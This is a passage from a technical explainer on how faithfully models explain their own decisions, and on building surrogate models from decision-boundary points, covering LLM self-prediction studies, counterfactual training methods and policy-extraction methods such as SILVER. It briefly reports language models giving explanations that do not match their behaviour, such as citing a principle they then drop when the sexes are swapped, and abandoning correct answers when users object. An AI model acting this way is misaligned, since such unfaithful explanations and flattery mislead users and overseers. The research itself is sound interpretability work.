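This is compatible with the failures on the full tables because predicting a decision usually takes less information than locating the boundary. Suppose our language model's explanation for refusing Ben is that his debt is too high for his income. From this we can predict that the model would accept him with no debt, but not that cutting his debt by 50 would leave the decision unchanged and cutting it by 100 would flip it. The 2026 study also groups numbers into bands, such as ages 40 to 50, so its predictors never have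 to distinguish a 47-year-old patient from a 48-year-old. On the income table, a single year of age could determine whether a counterfactual was valid.

The gains are also averages. Even for the best models, about two-thirds of the wrong predictions remained. Between 5 and 15 percent of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the sexes were swapped.

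Mayne, Kang and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better by 1.7 to 4.3 points, which the team takes as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the replacements provided about nine-tenths of the gain, so most of it doesn't depend on self-knowledge. The remaining advantage could also come from similarity. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an objection to earlier evidence of this kind, that models are better at predicting similar models and each model is most similar to itself.

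### Do newer models do better?

Newer models have replaced all seven from the full-table test, but studies from 2026 still find similar weaknesses. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) gave 150 medical exam questions to six models, including GLM-4.7 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. They asked for the smallest realistic change to each case that would make a particular other answer correct. This test is stricter than checking whether the answer flips, because an automated judge also had to rate the change as plausible. Of 900 attempts, 228 (25.3 percent) succeeded. In one success, doubling a patient's weight doubled the correct dose of a drug. In one failure, GPT-4o mini changed the sex of a patient with an inflamed bowel from male to female, and its answer stayed the same. The best model, MedGemma 27B, answered 87.1 percent of the original questions correctly but produced valid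 changes for only 63.3 percent.

Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, asked models in advance which factual questions their forecasts would depend on. They then generated many forecasts of the same event and compared them in pairs to find the questions on which the forecasts differed. For one basketball game, GPT-5.4 nano suggested that free throws might be decisive, but its forecasts differed on whether one team had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. Overall, the predicted and observed questions overlapped less than two groups made by pooling all the questions and dividing them at random, so the models were listing systematically different questions from the ones on which their forecasts differed. Predictions made after reading a single forecast were better but still missed many of these questions.

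Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models how often they would behave in ways such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. Across nine evaluations, these estimates correlated at only 0.04 with the models' measured behavior. Showing a model the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking it about "capable AI agents in general" did about as well, at 0.28. Self-reports from Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were not detectably better than those from smaller models, although the data are consistent with a modest improvement.

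None of these three studies measures the distance to the nearest flip, so it is unclear how current models would score on the full tables. A model that can run code could also query a copy of itself, but its answer would then come from querying. Blandfort and Pawar similarly suggest that a system could describe itself accurately by consulting a record of its own behavior. In their tests, however, a separate model made better predictions from such a record than the model whose behavior was recorded.

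### Training models to describe their own decisions

If models predict their own decisions badly because their training doesn't reward predicting them well, training might help. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) hid each word of a text in turn to find the one that most affected the model's answer. They then replaced that word to make a counterfactual, and trained the model to produce such counterfactuals. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the share of its one-word edits to tweets that changed its answer rose from 30.3 to 59.5 percent. When the model was trained on the correct sentiment labels instead, the share was 27.0 percent. On pairs of sentences, however, training on counterfactuals lowered the share from 24.3 to 19.2 percent.

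A model can learn to predict its decisions without learning to explain them. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, inserted words such as "secretly" into questions and trained two models to predict whether the insertion would flip their answer. The correlation between prediction and outcome rose from near zero to over 0.66, but the models' explanations still failed to mention insertions that had changed the answer. Getting the models to mention them took reinforcement learning that rewarded mentioning an insertion only if it had flipped the answer. The skill transferred to new datasets, but it transferred weakly, if at all, between random insertions and phrases that express the user's opinion.

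Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded a model for written reasoning that let another model predict its answer to a changed question. Their method raised the predictor's score by 35 points when the change added or removed a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, but by only 2 points for more general changes. Knowing that a model follows hints is useful, but it reveals little about where else the model's decisions change.

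Other experiments come closer to the kind of boundary report we would want. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026), Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features, and the models then reported those weights accurately. For our bank, this would mean reporting that debt counts twice as much as income. In *Self-CTRL* (2026), Pres, Ruis and colleagues trained a model to simulate biased coins, then rewarded it for stating biases that matched its own simulated flips. On coins left out of this second stage, the match between stated and actual bias rose from an R² of 0.24 to 0.64. In a separate experiment, they rewarded the model for giving rules that described which requests it would refuse. Another model used these rules to predict refusals on new requests, and its accuracy rose from 36 to 92 percent.

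Training can also make a description accurate by changing the decisions it describes. Pres and colleagues did this deliberately in another version by rewarding the model for following its stated rules. The model's failure rate on a test of harmful requests fell from 15.0 to 0.5 percent. This can make a model safer, but it doesn't explain the original model. Training can also change decisions unintentionally. When Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behavior, the models became better at predicting the recorded behavior, but their actual behavior also changed. We therefore have to query a model again after such training to find out whether its description still fits.

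## What goes wrong when boundary points are treated as an ordinary dataset?

A boundary dataset consists of boundary points and the labels a model gives them when queried. Standard methods for training and scoring a surrogate assume that the examples resemble the inputs the model normally receives, in roughly the same proportions. A boundary dataset violates this assumption by design. If the standard methods are used on it anyway, the surrogate can put its boundary in the wrong place, get a misleading score, and miss whole regions where the model decides differently.

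### Why the surrogate's boundary shifts

Suppose a classifier accepts numbers from 0.62 upwards, and we know only that it refuses 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and accepts 0.7 and 0.9. Many learning algorithms place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest example on either side, so they would put it at 0.60, halfway between 0.5 and 0.7. Now we add the closest counterfactual for each refused number, which is 0.62 in all three cases, with the label "accept". The halfway point moves to 0.56, which is further from the true boundary, so adding correctly labelled points has made the surrogate worse.

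The algorithm treats 0.62 as a typical accepted number, with other accepted numbers on both sides of it, but 0.62 is a counterfactual, so the other accepted numbers are all above it. If we also had counterfactuals for the accepted numbers, they would lie just below 0.62, and the halfway point would be almost exactly right. So the shift is worst when all the counterfactuals come from one side. This is common, because a bank may tell refused applicants what would have got them a loan but has little reason to tell accepted ones how they could have been refused.

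The usual way of training neural networks has a similar effect, although they have no explicit halfway rule. For an example labelled "accept", the standard loss is −ln p, where p is the surrogate's probability of acceptance. If the surrogate's boundary matches the model's exactly, each counterfactual has a p of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. Moving the boundary towards the refused side until p reaches 0.9 cuts the loss to 0.11. Training therefore moves the boundary in that direction unless refused examples are close enough to stop it.

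### A loss that stops at the boundary

Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, change the loss for counterfactuals and leave it alone for ordinary examples. If p is the surrogate's probability for a counterfactual and k is a constant, usually 0.5, the loss is

−k ln p − (1 − k) ln(1 − p) − h(k) when p ≤ k, and 0 when p > k.

The term h(k) makes the loss zero at p = k. With k at 0.5, a counterfactual that the surrogate accepts with probability 0.3 adds a loss of 0.09, and one at 0.5 or above adds nothing. Training with this clamping, as Dissanayake and Dutta call it, still corrects a surrogate that rejects a counterfactual, but pushing the boundary past the counterfactual no longer reduces the loss.

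A simpler idea is to give every counterfactual a target of exactly 0.5, but this worked poorly when tested. Search methods often overshoot the boundary, and a surrogate should be free to assign a high acceptance probability to a point well inside the accepted region.

They used 400 queries and one-sided counterfactuals to compare clamping with the older practice of treating counterfactuals as ordinary examples. The table gives the surrogates' fidelity to the original neural network, in percent, with ordinary treatment first in each cell and clamping second.

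| Dataset | Held-out real records | Random inputs, evenly spread |
|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 91 / 94 | 84 / 91 |
| COMPAS (re-offending) | 92 / 96 | 94 / 96 |
| DCCC (credit card default) | 89 / 99 | 95 / 96 |
| HELOC (home equity credit) | 91 / 96 | 92 / 94 |

These surrogates had the same architecture as the original network. When the surrogates had an extra layer, clamping still gained three to seven points on real records, but on evenly spread inputs it gained nothing for two of the four datasets.

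The benefit also depends on how close the counterfactuals are to the boundary. Dissanayake and Dutta tried six ways of generating them for the HELOC data, and most produced points farther inside the accepted region than the closest-point search did. With one autoencoder-based generator, clamping lowered fidelity on evenly spread inputs from 85 to 78 percent at 200 queries, possibly because a point deep inside the accepted region is a typical accepted input, so the ordinary label suits it and clamping discards useful information.

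Clamping uses the position of each counterfactual but ignores which input it came from. Dissanayake and Dutta prove that the line from an input to its closest counterfactual, by straight-line distance, meets a smooth boundary at right angles. Ben's closest counterfactual adds 40 to his income and takes 80 off his debt, a ratio of 1 to −2, which matches the ratio of the bank's weights. For a linear model, one input and its closest counterfactual are enough to recover the boundary. If only refusals come with counterfactuals, recovering the boundary this way takes at least one refused query. When refusals fill a share v of the input space, n random queries include at least one refusal with probability 1 − (1 − v)ⁿ, so with v at 10 percent it takes 22 queries for a 90 percent chance.

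When the boundary is curved, each pair gives only a flat piece that touches it at one point. Dissanayake and Dutta show that if the accepted region has a smooth edge and is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points), the surrogate's error falls in proportion to n^(−2/(d−1)) for n such pairs in d dimensions. With 11 features, halving the error takes 32 times as many pairs.

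### Letting counterfactuals count for both classes

A counterfactual near the boundary resembles the refused inputs almost as much as the accepted ones. Zhao, Cao and colleagues therefore use it as a partial example of both classes in *Classifier Reconstruction Through Counterfactual-Aware Wasserstein Prototypes* (2025). For each class, they build a prototype, a cloud of points that averages the class's own inputs with the counterfactuals. The surrogate then assigns a new input to the class with the nearer prototype.

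The average relies on the Wasserstein distance, which measures the least effort needed to move one cloud of points onto another. If P is the cloud of a class's own inputs, C is the cloud of counterfactuals and W is the Wasserstein distance, the prototype Q is the cloud that minimises

W(Q, P)² + λ W(Q, C)².

A larger λ moves the prototype closer to the counterfactuals. The 2025 method sets λ to 0.5 and adds a penalty if the counterfactuals are closer to one prototype than to the other. With 300 queries, its fidelity was 93 or 94 percent on four datasets, compared with 87 to 90 percent for clamping and 85 to 88 percent for treating the counterfactuals as ordinary data.

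In *RECAST*, Zhao, Krieger and colleagues (2026) develop the method further and calculate the weight of the counterfactuals from the distances between the three clouds. They test it with 100 queries on neural networks and other models.

| Dataset | Ordinary treatment | Clamping | RECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 80.1 | 84.3 | 90.8 |
| COMPAS | 41.5 | 76.5 | 85.5 |
| HELOC | 42.7 | 64.4 | 69.6 |
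| California Housing | 45.9 | 71.6 | 71.2 |

RECAST also scored highest in all eight comparisons where the original model was a logistic regression or a decision tree. Its fidelity hardly depended on the counterfactual generator. On the Adult data, it stayed between 91.0 and 92.3 percent across five generators, while fidelity ranged from 73.5 to 90.3 percent with clamping and from 35.7 to 93.3 percent with ordinary treatment.

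Three of the scores for ordinary treatment are below 50 percent, so those surrogates agreed with the model less often than a coin toss would. Dissanayake and Dutta found a much smaller effect. With 100 queries on HELOC, they measured 91 percent for ordinary treatment and 95 percent for clamping. The two teams used different networks and generated their counterfactuals differently. Both found that boundary shift is real and that clamping reduces it, but the size of the problem evidently depends a great deal on the setup.

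RECAST probably does well with so little data because its surrogate always has a flat boundary. The squared Wasserstein distance from a single input x to a prototype is |x − m|² + s, where m is the prototype's mean and s is the total variance of its points. When we set the distances to the two prototypes equal, |x|² cancels and leaves a linear equation. A flat boundary has few parameters to estimate, so 100 queries can be enough, but it can't follow a curve however many queries we add. This fits the team's finding that the advantage fades as the number of queries grows, until a surrogate trained without any counterfactuals does as well. It also makes the 2025 results less surprising, since all the original models in that study were logistic regressions, which also have flat boundaries.

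### One surrogate, two very different scores

Even if the surrogate's boundary is in the right place, boundary points can give a misleading picture of its fidelity. Suppose that 5 percent of a model's inputs lie near its boundary, and that a surrogate agrees with the model on 70 percent of these and 99 percent of the rest. Its overall fidelity is

0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.9755,

or 97.55 percent. A test set made up of boundary points would give the same surrogate 70 percent.

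Both figures are correct. Out of 10,000 inputs, the surrogate gets 245 wrong, and 150 of these are among the 500 near the boundary. Someone who sees only the 97.55 percent won't know that the surrogate misdescribes three in ten borderline decisions, and the 70 percent alone might lead someone to discard a surrogate that is almost always right for the other 95 percent of inputs.

Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measured a gap of this kind. He trained a neural network on points that form two interlocking crescents, chose 50 places on its boundary and fitted a logistic surrogate to a wide random sample around each. Within a distance of 0.3 of the chosen place, the average squared difference between the two models' probabilities was 0.109. Beyond 0.7 it was 0.044. Only 4.3 percent of the test points fell in the inner region, so the overall figure was 0.054, about half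 the error in that region. Every sample was centred on the boundary, so centring a wide sample there doesn't guarantee a good fit there.

### Weighting the points back

If we know how much more often we sampled some inputs than others, we can correct for it. Suppose we test the surrogate from the example on 500 inputs near the boundary and 500 from elsewhere. It agrees with the model on 350 and 495 of them, so the raw score is 84.5 percent, which describes neither region nor the whole. To correct it, we weight each input by its region's share of all inputs divided by its share of the test set. This gives 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 near the boundary and 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 elsewhere, and the weighted score is

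(350 × 0.1 + 495 × 1.9) / 1,000 = 0.9755.

The mixed test set also gives a much more precise estimate of fidelity near the boundary. A random sample of 1,000 would contain only about 50 inputs from that region, giving a standard error of 6.5 percentage points. With 500 inputs from that region, the standard error is 2 points.

Weighting gets more complicated when each choice depends on the labels already obtained. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derive weights for choosing M inputs one by one from a pool of N. If the procedure had probability q of choosing the input it took at step m, that input's weight is

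1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1).

When every remaining input is equally likely, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is 1. When M is small compared with N, an input with ten times that probability gets a weight of about 0.1, as in the example.

The correction works only if every input in the pool has some chance of being selected. No weighting of a test set that contains only boundary points can recover the 97.55 percent, because the other 95 percent of inputs never appear in it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest choosing some inputs at random and the rest with the search procedure. The formula also assumes the chosen inputs come from the pool. A counterfactual usually comes from a search and may match no real applicant, so there is no frequency to weight it by. A surrogate's test labels come from the model, so if the model is easy to query, it's simpler to test the surrogate on a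 separate random sample of real inputs.

Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, warn that uncorrected selection does far more harm in testing than in training. If we test a model on the inputs where it is least certain, we will probably overestimate its error, because those inputs tend to be harder than average. They use the same weights to remove the bias and choose test inputs based on where a second model predicts errors. They advise against using the model under test to choose the inputs, since it can never disagree with its own predictions.

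In training, the bias can even help. Farquhar and colleagues fitted a straight line to curved data from a small number of chosen points. The points over-represented unusual inputs, which pulled the line away from the best fit to the whole pool. Weighting brought it almost back. But when they trained neural networks with about 80,000 parameters to classify images, weighting made no difference or slightly lowered accuracy. They explain this by two biases that partly cancel out. A flexible network fits its training examples better than new ones, so its training error underestimates its error on new examples. Deliberately chosen examples are harder than average, which raises the training error. Weighting removes only this second bias, which had been partly offsetting the first.

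Most local surrogates are like the straight line, so the training sample determines where they fit well. Weighting the sample to match the whole population improves a surrogate meant to imitate the model across all inputs, but it would defeat the purpose of the search if the surrogate is meant to describe the boundary.

### Regions that a boundary search never reaches

Suppose the classifier that accepts numbers from 0.62 upwards also accepts those between 0.10 and 0.12. A bisection that starts from 0 and 1 queries 0.5, which the classifier rejects, and then searches only above 0.5. It can locate the threshold at 0.62 to any precision. A surrogate fitted to the resulting boundary dataset would score perfectly on it but misclassify every number between 0.10 and 0.12.

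Refining the known boundary never reveals the island, but random queries can. If the numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 150 random queries give a 95 percent chance of finding it. This is a reason to draw queries from wherever inputs normally occur, including places where no boundary is known.

### TREPAN: querying inside each branch of a tree

Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN algorithm (1996), which extracts decision trees from neural networks, combines such sampling with directing queries to where the surrogate is weakest. It has six steps.

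1. Label the training examples with the network's own output, and start with a tree that has a single leaf.
2. Expand the leaf with the highest value of reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the leaf and fidelity is the tree's agreement with the network on those inputs.
3. If fewer than 1,000 training examples arrive there, generate more. Draw each feature at random from its values in the training data, keep to the conditions on the path from the root, and query the network for the labels.
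4. Choose the test that best separates the classes. It can be a single condition or an "m-of-n" test, such as "at least two of these three conditions hold".
5. Query the network on more inputs in each new branch. If it is clear with 95 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of them belong to one class, stop splitting that branch.
6. Repeat until the tree has 15 tests or no branch is left to split.

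The formula in step 2 balances the two scores from the fidelity example. If one leaf received the inputs near the boundary and another received the rest, their values would be 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015 and 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095. TREPAN would expand the boundary leaf first because it accounts for more of the disagreement, even though it receives few inputs.

An ordinary decision tree has fewer examples after every split, so it often chooses its lowest tests badly. Step 3 solves this problem by letting TREPAN generate as many examples as it needs at any depth. On data about protein-coding regions in DNA, TREPAN used 10 tests, and its predictions matched the network's on 92.4 percent of test cases. C4.5, a standard algorithm trained on the original labels, used 155 tests and was slightly less accurate than TREPAN (90.3 percent versus 91.4). On heart-disease records, C4.5 was 71.0 percent accurate,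 more than ten points below TREPAN.

TREPAN can still leave out an island. In the example, its first test would probably separate the numbers below 0.62, and the island makes up 3.2 percent of those. The branch would therefore be 96.8 percent refusals, which is pure enough for step 5 to stop splitting it. The tree would then omit the island even though some of the queries fell inside it. With a stricter threshold of 99 percent, TREPAN would keep splitting the branch.

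### Bastani's method: sampling from a model of the inputs

TREPAN samples each feature separately, so it ignores most of the ways features vary together. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) first estimates the joint distribution of the inputs.

1. Fit a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the training inputs. Each one describes a cluster, so the mixture captures some of the relationships between features.
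2. Start with a single leaf that gives the model's most common output.
3. For each leaf, draw n new inputs from the part of the mixture that satisfies the leaf's conditions, and label them with the model.
4. Find the test that would most reduce the impurity of the leaf. Impurity is (1 − the sum of the squared class shares) × the share of inputs that reach the leaf.
5. Split the leaf with the largest reduction, and repeat until the tree reaches a set size or no split helps.

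In the island example, the first split is at 0.62 and lowers the impurity from 0.48 to 0.039. With n at 1,000, the sample from the branch below 0.62 contains about 32 accepted numbers. The best next splits are at 0.12 and 0.10, so a tree with three tests reproduces the model completely. But the split at 0.12 lowers the impurity by only 0.005, so a tree with many other boundaries to describe might reach its size limit before making that split.

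Bastani and colleagues prove that as n grows, the tree approaches the one that the same procedure would build with unlimited queries. That tree may still differ from the model, because its size is limited and each split is only the best available at that step. More queries also make the explanation more stable. When the team extracted ten trees from a random forest that predicts diabetes, 52 percent of the corresponding tests in any two trees were identical with n at 2,000, and 67 percent with n at 20,000. An older method draws inputs from the whole distribution and discards those that don't reach the leaf, which means 99 out of every 100 draws for a leaf that receives 1 percent of inputs. With that method, the figures were 22 and 25 percent.

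On all 12 problems in the main comparison, the new trees matched the original models better than trees fitted only to the training inputs, labelled by those models. The gains varied widely. For a random forest trained on prostate cancer data, F1 agreement (1 is perfect) rose from 0.818 to 0.900, but for one trained on breast cancer data it rose only from 0.945 to 0.957.

The trees also showed behavior that depends on a combination of conditions. In the diabetes model, one branch contained patients over 50 with high cholesterol, and among them a diagnosis such as a fungal nail infection lowered the predicted risk. A physician suggested that patients with such a diagnosis had at least seen a doctor recently, who may have advised them on reducing their risk. The correlation between abdominal pain and high risk was close to zero (0.008) across all patients but −0.098 in this branch. A search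 around a single patient outside this branch would be unlikely to find this pattern.

In a test with 46 graduate students, 91 percent correctly answered a question about which parts of the tree applied to a group of patients, compared with 65 percent for a similar question about a list of if-then rules. But the trees are weak at the boundary. Each node compares one feature with a threshold, so a tree turns the sloping line of our bank's rule into a staircase, and a short tree can have only a few steps. It makes sense to use random queries to find the regions and a boundary search to draw their edges.

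### Which scores to report

A report on a surrogate should give its fidelity separately for a random sample of ordinary inputs and for inputs near the boundary. The second figure means little unless the report also defines "near" and gives the share of inputs that meet the definition. In the RECAST experiments, Zhao and colleagues count an input as near if the model's probability is within 0.05 of one half. When they added noise to the test inputs, the methods differed more in this group than overall. Burger also recommends keeping such figures separate, because how to combine them depends on what the explanation is for.

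Fidelity also needs a baseline. If a bank accepts 97 percent of applicants, a surrogate that accepts everyone has a fidelity of 97 percent. Burger's skill score compares the two:

skill = 1 − (surrogate's disagreement / baseline's disagreement).

A fidelity of 97.55 percent then gives a skill of 1 − 2.45/3, or about 0.18. If the bank accepted only half of its applicants, the same fidelity would give a skill of 0.95. Burger calculates skill from squared differences between probabilities instead of counting disagreements, and his baseline is a constant probability. In his crescent experiment, the average skill was 0.74 overall and 0.26 close to the boundary.

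Measuring the surrogate's error separately for each decision, and for each branch if the surrogate is a tree, helps reveal islands. The size of the random sample also limits how large an undetected island could be. If 1,000 random queries produce no disagreement, we can be 95 percent confident that the surrogate is wrong on less than 0.3 percent of inputs.

Finally, the report should include how well the surrogate performs the original task. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted linear surrogates to neural networks that predict numbers. Some matched their network closely but predicted the real outcomes worse than a linear model trained directly on the data, so they had not captured what made the network useful.

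The gap can be much larger for a policy, where a few wrong actions may be enough to cause failure. In *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) extracted trees from a policy that balances a pole on a moving cart. Their tree, fitted with the extra queries, chose the same action as the policy in 86.8 percent of test states, and a tree fitted without them did so in 83.8 percent. When each tree controlled the cart, the first earned a reward of 190.0 and the second earned 35.6, compared with 200 for the policy.

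## Can a policy be rewritten as rules from its boundary states?

When Bastani and colleagues turned a pole-balancing policy into a decision tree, they queried the policy on inputs from across its usual range. Two papers from 2025 use far fewer states, fitting a readable rule only to those where the policy is about to switch from one action to another. A 2026 paper with the same lead author as the second drops this selection and uses every state the policy visits.

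All three papers study deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns a policy by trial and error from rewards. Their agents were trained with three standard algorithms, DQN, PPO and A2C.

### Dividing the credit for an action

The search for boundary states begins with Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a team's earnings among its players. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) applies them to policies. The features of a state are the players, and the policy's output is what they earn together. The credit for feature i is

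φᵢ = the sum over C of |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! × [v(C with i) − v(C)],

where n is the number of features and C runs over every group of the other features. The term v(C) is the policy's average output when we know only the features in C. The average covers states that the policy visits and that match the known features.

Suppose a policy for balancing a pole takes in the pole's lean and rotation speed, both scaled to run from −1 (left) to 1 (right). It outputs 1 (push right) if lean + speed > 0, and 0 (push left) otherwise. The two features are independent, and each is spread evenly over its range. At a lean of 0.6 and a speed of 0.2, the policy pushes right.

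If we know neither feature, the average output is 0.5. Knowing only the lean raises it to 0.8, because any speed above −0.6 then leads to a push to the right. Knowing only the speed raises it to 0.6. Lean therefore adds 0.3 if we learn it first and 0.4 if we learn it second, so its credit is the average, 0.35. Speed adds 0.1 or 0.2, for a credit of 0.15. These credits are Shapley values, which always sum to the output minus the average output, in this case 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

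An exact calculation of Shapley values covers every group of features, 16 groups for four features and 65,536 for 16, and must be repeated for each state. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, call this amount of computation an obstacle and propose a faster approximation.

### SILVER: from credits to a rule

In *From Explainability to Interpretability*, Li, Siddique and Cao (2025) use these credits to find boundary states. Their method, which later papers call SILVER, has six steps.

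1. Run the trained policy and store the states it visits.
2. Calculate the credit of every feature in each state. The list of credits is the state's Shapley vector.
3. Sort the vectors into as many clusters as there are actions, using k-means, an algorithm that keeps points as close as possible to the centre of their cluster.
4. For each pair of clusters, find the vector that is equally far from both centres.
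5. Look up the stored state that this vector came from, and treat it as a boundary state.
6. Fit a linear regression to the boundary states. The resulting equation divides the states that get one action from those that get the other.

Li and colleagues tested SILVER on CartPole, a simulation in which an agent keeps a pole upright by pushing a cart left or right. For the DQN agent, the rule is to push left if

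−0.5 × position − 0.687 × speed − 1.09 × angle − rotation speed − 0.018 > 0,

and to push right otherwise. If the cart is still and centred and the pole leans 0.05 to the right without rotating, the left side is −0.07, so the rule pushes right and moves the cart back under the pole. If the pole is already swinging back at a speed of 0.1, the left side is 0.03 and the rule pushes left to slow it down. Over ten episodes, the rules for all three agents earned the maximum score of 500.

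This shows that a one-line rule can play CartPole, but the paper doesn't report how often the rules chose the same action as the networks. It is also unclear how many boundary states were used to derive each rule. With two actions there is only one pair of clusters, so the published algorithm selects one state. But it takes at least four points to determine a flat boundary across four features, and Li and colleagues refer to several states.

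Their second test was MountainCar, in which a car in a valley has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb out. The rule for the DQN agent makes sense, since it pushes the car roughly in the direction it is already moving. The rule for the PPO agent is to push left if

0.35 × position − speed − 0.3 > 0.

In the standard version of the game, position runs from −1.2 to 0.6 and speed from −0.07 to 0.07. The left side is therefore never above −0.02, so the rule always pushes right. The rule for the A2C agent also always pushes right. A car that always pushes right never gets out of the valley, yet Li and colleagues report that both rules outscored the networks they came from. Either the rules use rescaled features or the printed coefficients are not the ones the team tested.

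### What does the selection rule measure?

Li and colleagues prove that for a deterministic policy, every Shapley vector lies equally far from a plane that separates the actions. They present this as the foundation of their method, but it means we can't use distance from the plane to identify which states are near the policy's decision boundary.

Suppose a policy pushes right (output 1) in 60 percent of the states it visits and left (output 0) in the rest, so its average output is 0.6. The credits sum to 0.4 in every state where it pushes right and −0.6 in every state where it pushes left. On the plane halfway between these two groups, the credits sum to −0.1, which is 1/2 minus the average. (The paper's formula adds the average instead, which gives 1.1 and puts both groups on the same side.) With four features, every credit vector is 0.25 from the halfway plane, whether a tiny change to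 the state would change the action or no plausible change would.

SILVER selects states by their distances to the cluster centres, but these tell us nothing more in the example with lean and speed, although in principle they could. At a lean of 0.21 and a speed of −0.19, the policy only just pushes right. The credits there are 0.35 and 0.15, the same as in the earlier state with a lean of 0.6 and a speed of 0.2, which is well inside the region. If the clusters match the actions, their centres are at (0.25, 0.25) and (−0.25, −0.25). The squared distances to the two centres then differ by exactly 0.5 for every state, so all states tie and the rule has no basis for choosing one.

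The tie disappears if one feature matters more than the other. Suppose the policy pushes right when 3 × lean + speed > 0. The vector closest to equidistant then belongs to a state with a speed of 1 and a lean just above −0.33, where the two features have strong, opposite effects on the decision. This state is at one end of the boundary. But the rest of the ranking doesn't follow closeness to the boundary. A lean of 0 with a speed of 1 ranks ahead of a lean of 0.01 with a speed of 0.01, although the second state is much closer to the boundary.

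So for a deterministic policy, the rule favours states in which credit is divided among the features in an unusual way, often because the features favour different actions. Such states can be at the boundary, and a straight boundary can be drawn from its two ends, which may be why SILVER works on CartPole. But the rule misses boundary states in which no feature strongly favours an action, such as when the pole is almost upright and barely moving.

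The method makes more sense when the policy's output is a probability. The credits then sum to an action's probability minus its average probability. If the average is 0.5, the credits sum to 0.01 for a state with a probability of 0.51 and to 0.49 for a state with a probability of 0.99. States where the policy is undecided therefore lie near the halfway plane. Li and colleagues define credits for both deterministic and probabilistic outputs, but their proof covers only deterministic ones.

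The formula for the selection rule also lacks an absolute value. It minimises one squared distance minus the other, so, taken literally, it selects the state most firmly on one side. The algorithm in the 2025 extension includes the absolute value.

### Asking the policy for the action

In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), Qian, Nguyen and colleagues extend SILVER to Atari video games with many actions. They select boundary states as before, but after looking up each state, they give it to the policy and label it with the action the policy takes. They then fit a decision tree, a linear regression or a logistic regression to the labelled states.

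With two actions, a state between the clusters is at least between the correct pair of actions, but with more actions it may not be. Suppose a policy fires a spacecraft's left engine (action 1), main engine (action 2) and right engine (action 3) equally often. If the credits explain the action number, they sum to −1, 0 and 1 respectively. They also sum to 0 on the plane halfway between "left engine" and "right engine", so all the main-engine states lie on that plane. SILVER could therefore mistake a state where the policy always fires the main engine for a boundary state between left and right.

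Qian, Nguyen and colleagues make the similar point that a state may be close to several clusters at once, so its position doesn't show which action it represents. Querying the policy gives the right label and takes almost no extra work, because the network is already available, but it doesn't make the state a boundary state. In the spacecraft example, the state would be correctly labelled "main engine" but might still be far from any change of action.

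### Nine clusters for four actions

The researchers applied the extension to MsPacman, which has nine actions, and RoadRunner, which has 18. For each agent, they recorded 1,000 episodes and used a neural network to compress the screen images into 16 numbers. The surrogates learned from one boundary state per pair of clusters, which made 36 states for MsPacman's nine clusters and 153 for RoadRunner's 18.

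K-means returns as many clusters as we ask for and doesn't use the actions to form them. Suppose an agent always takes the same action. The credits can still differ between states if they explain the network's internal scores or if the calculation is approximate. K-means would then group the states by those differences, and SILVER would draw boundaries for a policy that has none. The extension's query would at least reveal the problem, because every state would get the same label.

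The published results show that the clusters don't correspond to actions. For the PPO agent in MsPacman, the logistic regression has equations for only four actions, numbered 5 to 8, so the 36 boundary states seem to have only four different labels. If each of the nine clusters stood for a different action, five of them would stand for actions that never appear as labels. Those five clusters form ten pairs, and the boundary state selected for each pair would have a label that matches neither of its two actions. For the A2C agent in RoadRunner, the regression covers five of the 18 actions, and the same would be true of 78 of the 153 boundary states.

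It is also unclear which output the credits explain. Two of the PPO agent's boundary states in MsPacman have the label 6, but their credits sum to 1.88 and 0.95. If the credits explained the action number, the sums would be equal. For the DQN agent, one sum is about 253, although the action numbers only go up to 8. The credits probably explain scores inside the network. If so, the problem of equal distances may not arise, but closeness to a cluster's centre still isn't the same as closeness to a change of action.

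Thirty-six states are also few for 16 features, since a linear rule can often fit even random labels on so few points. The risk is smaller here because many of the features are always zero. The linear regression for the PPO agent in MsPacman uses only eight of them. But a tree can keep splitting until it fits any labels on 36 distinct states, so fitting them is not evidence that it describes the policy. The paper's worked examples all apply a surrogate to states from its own boundary dataset.

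One of these examples also shows the limits of the rules as explanations. The tree for the PPO agent chooses action 7 when feature 12 is at most 14,173, feature 4 at most 2,305 and feature 2 at most 6,695. These steps are easy to follow, but it isn't known what the features represent. Qian, Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using models that link images to language to find features with a clear meaning.

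### Good players and good imitators

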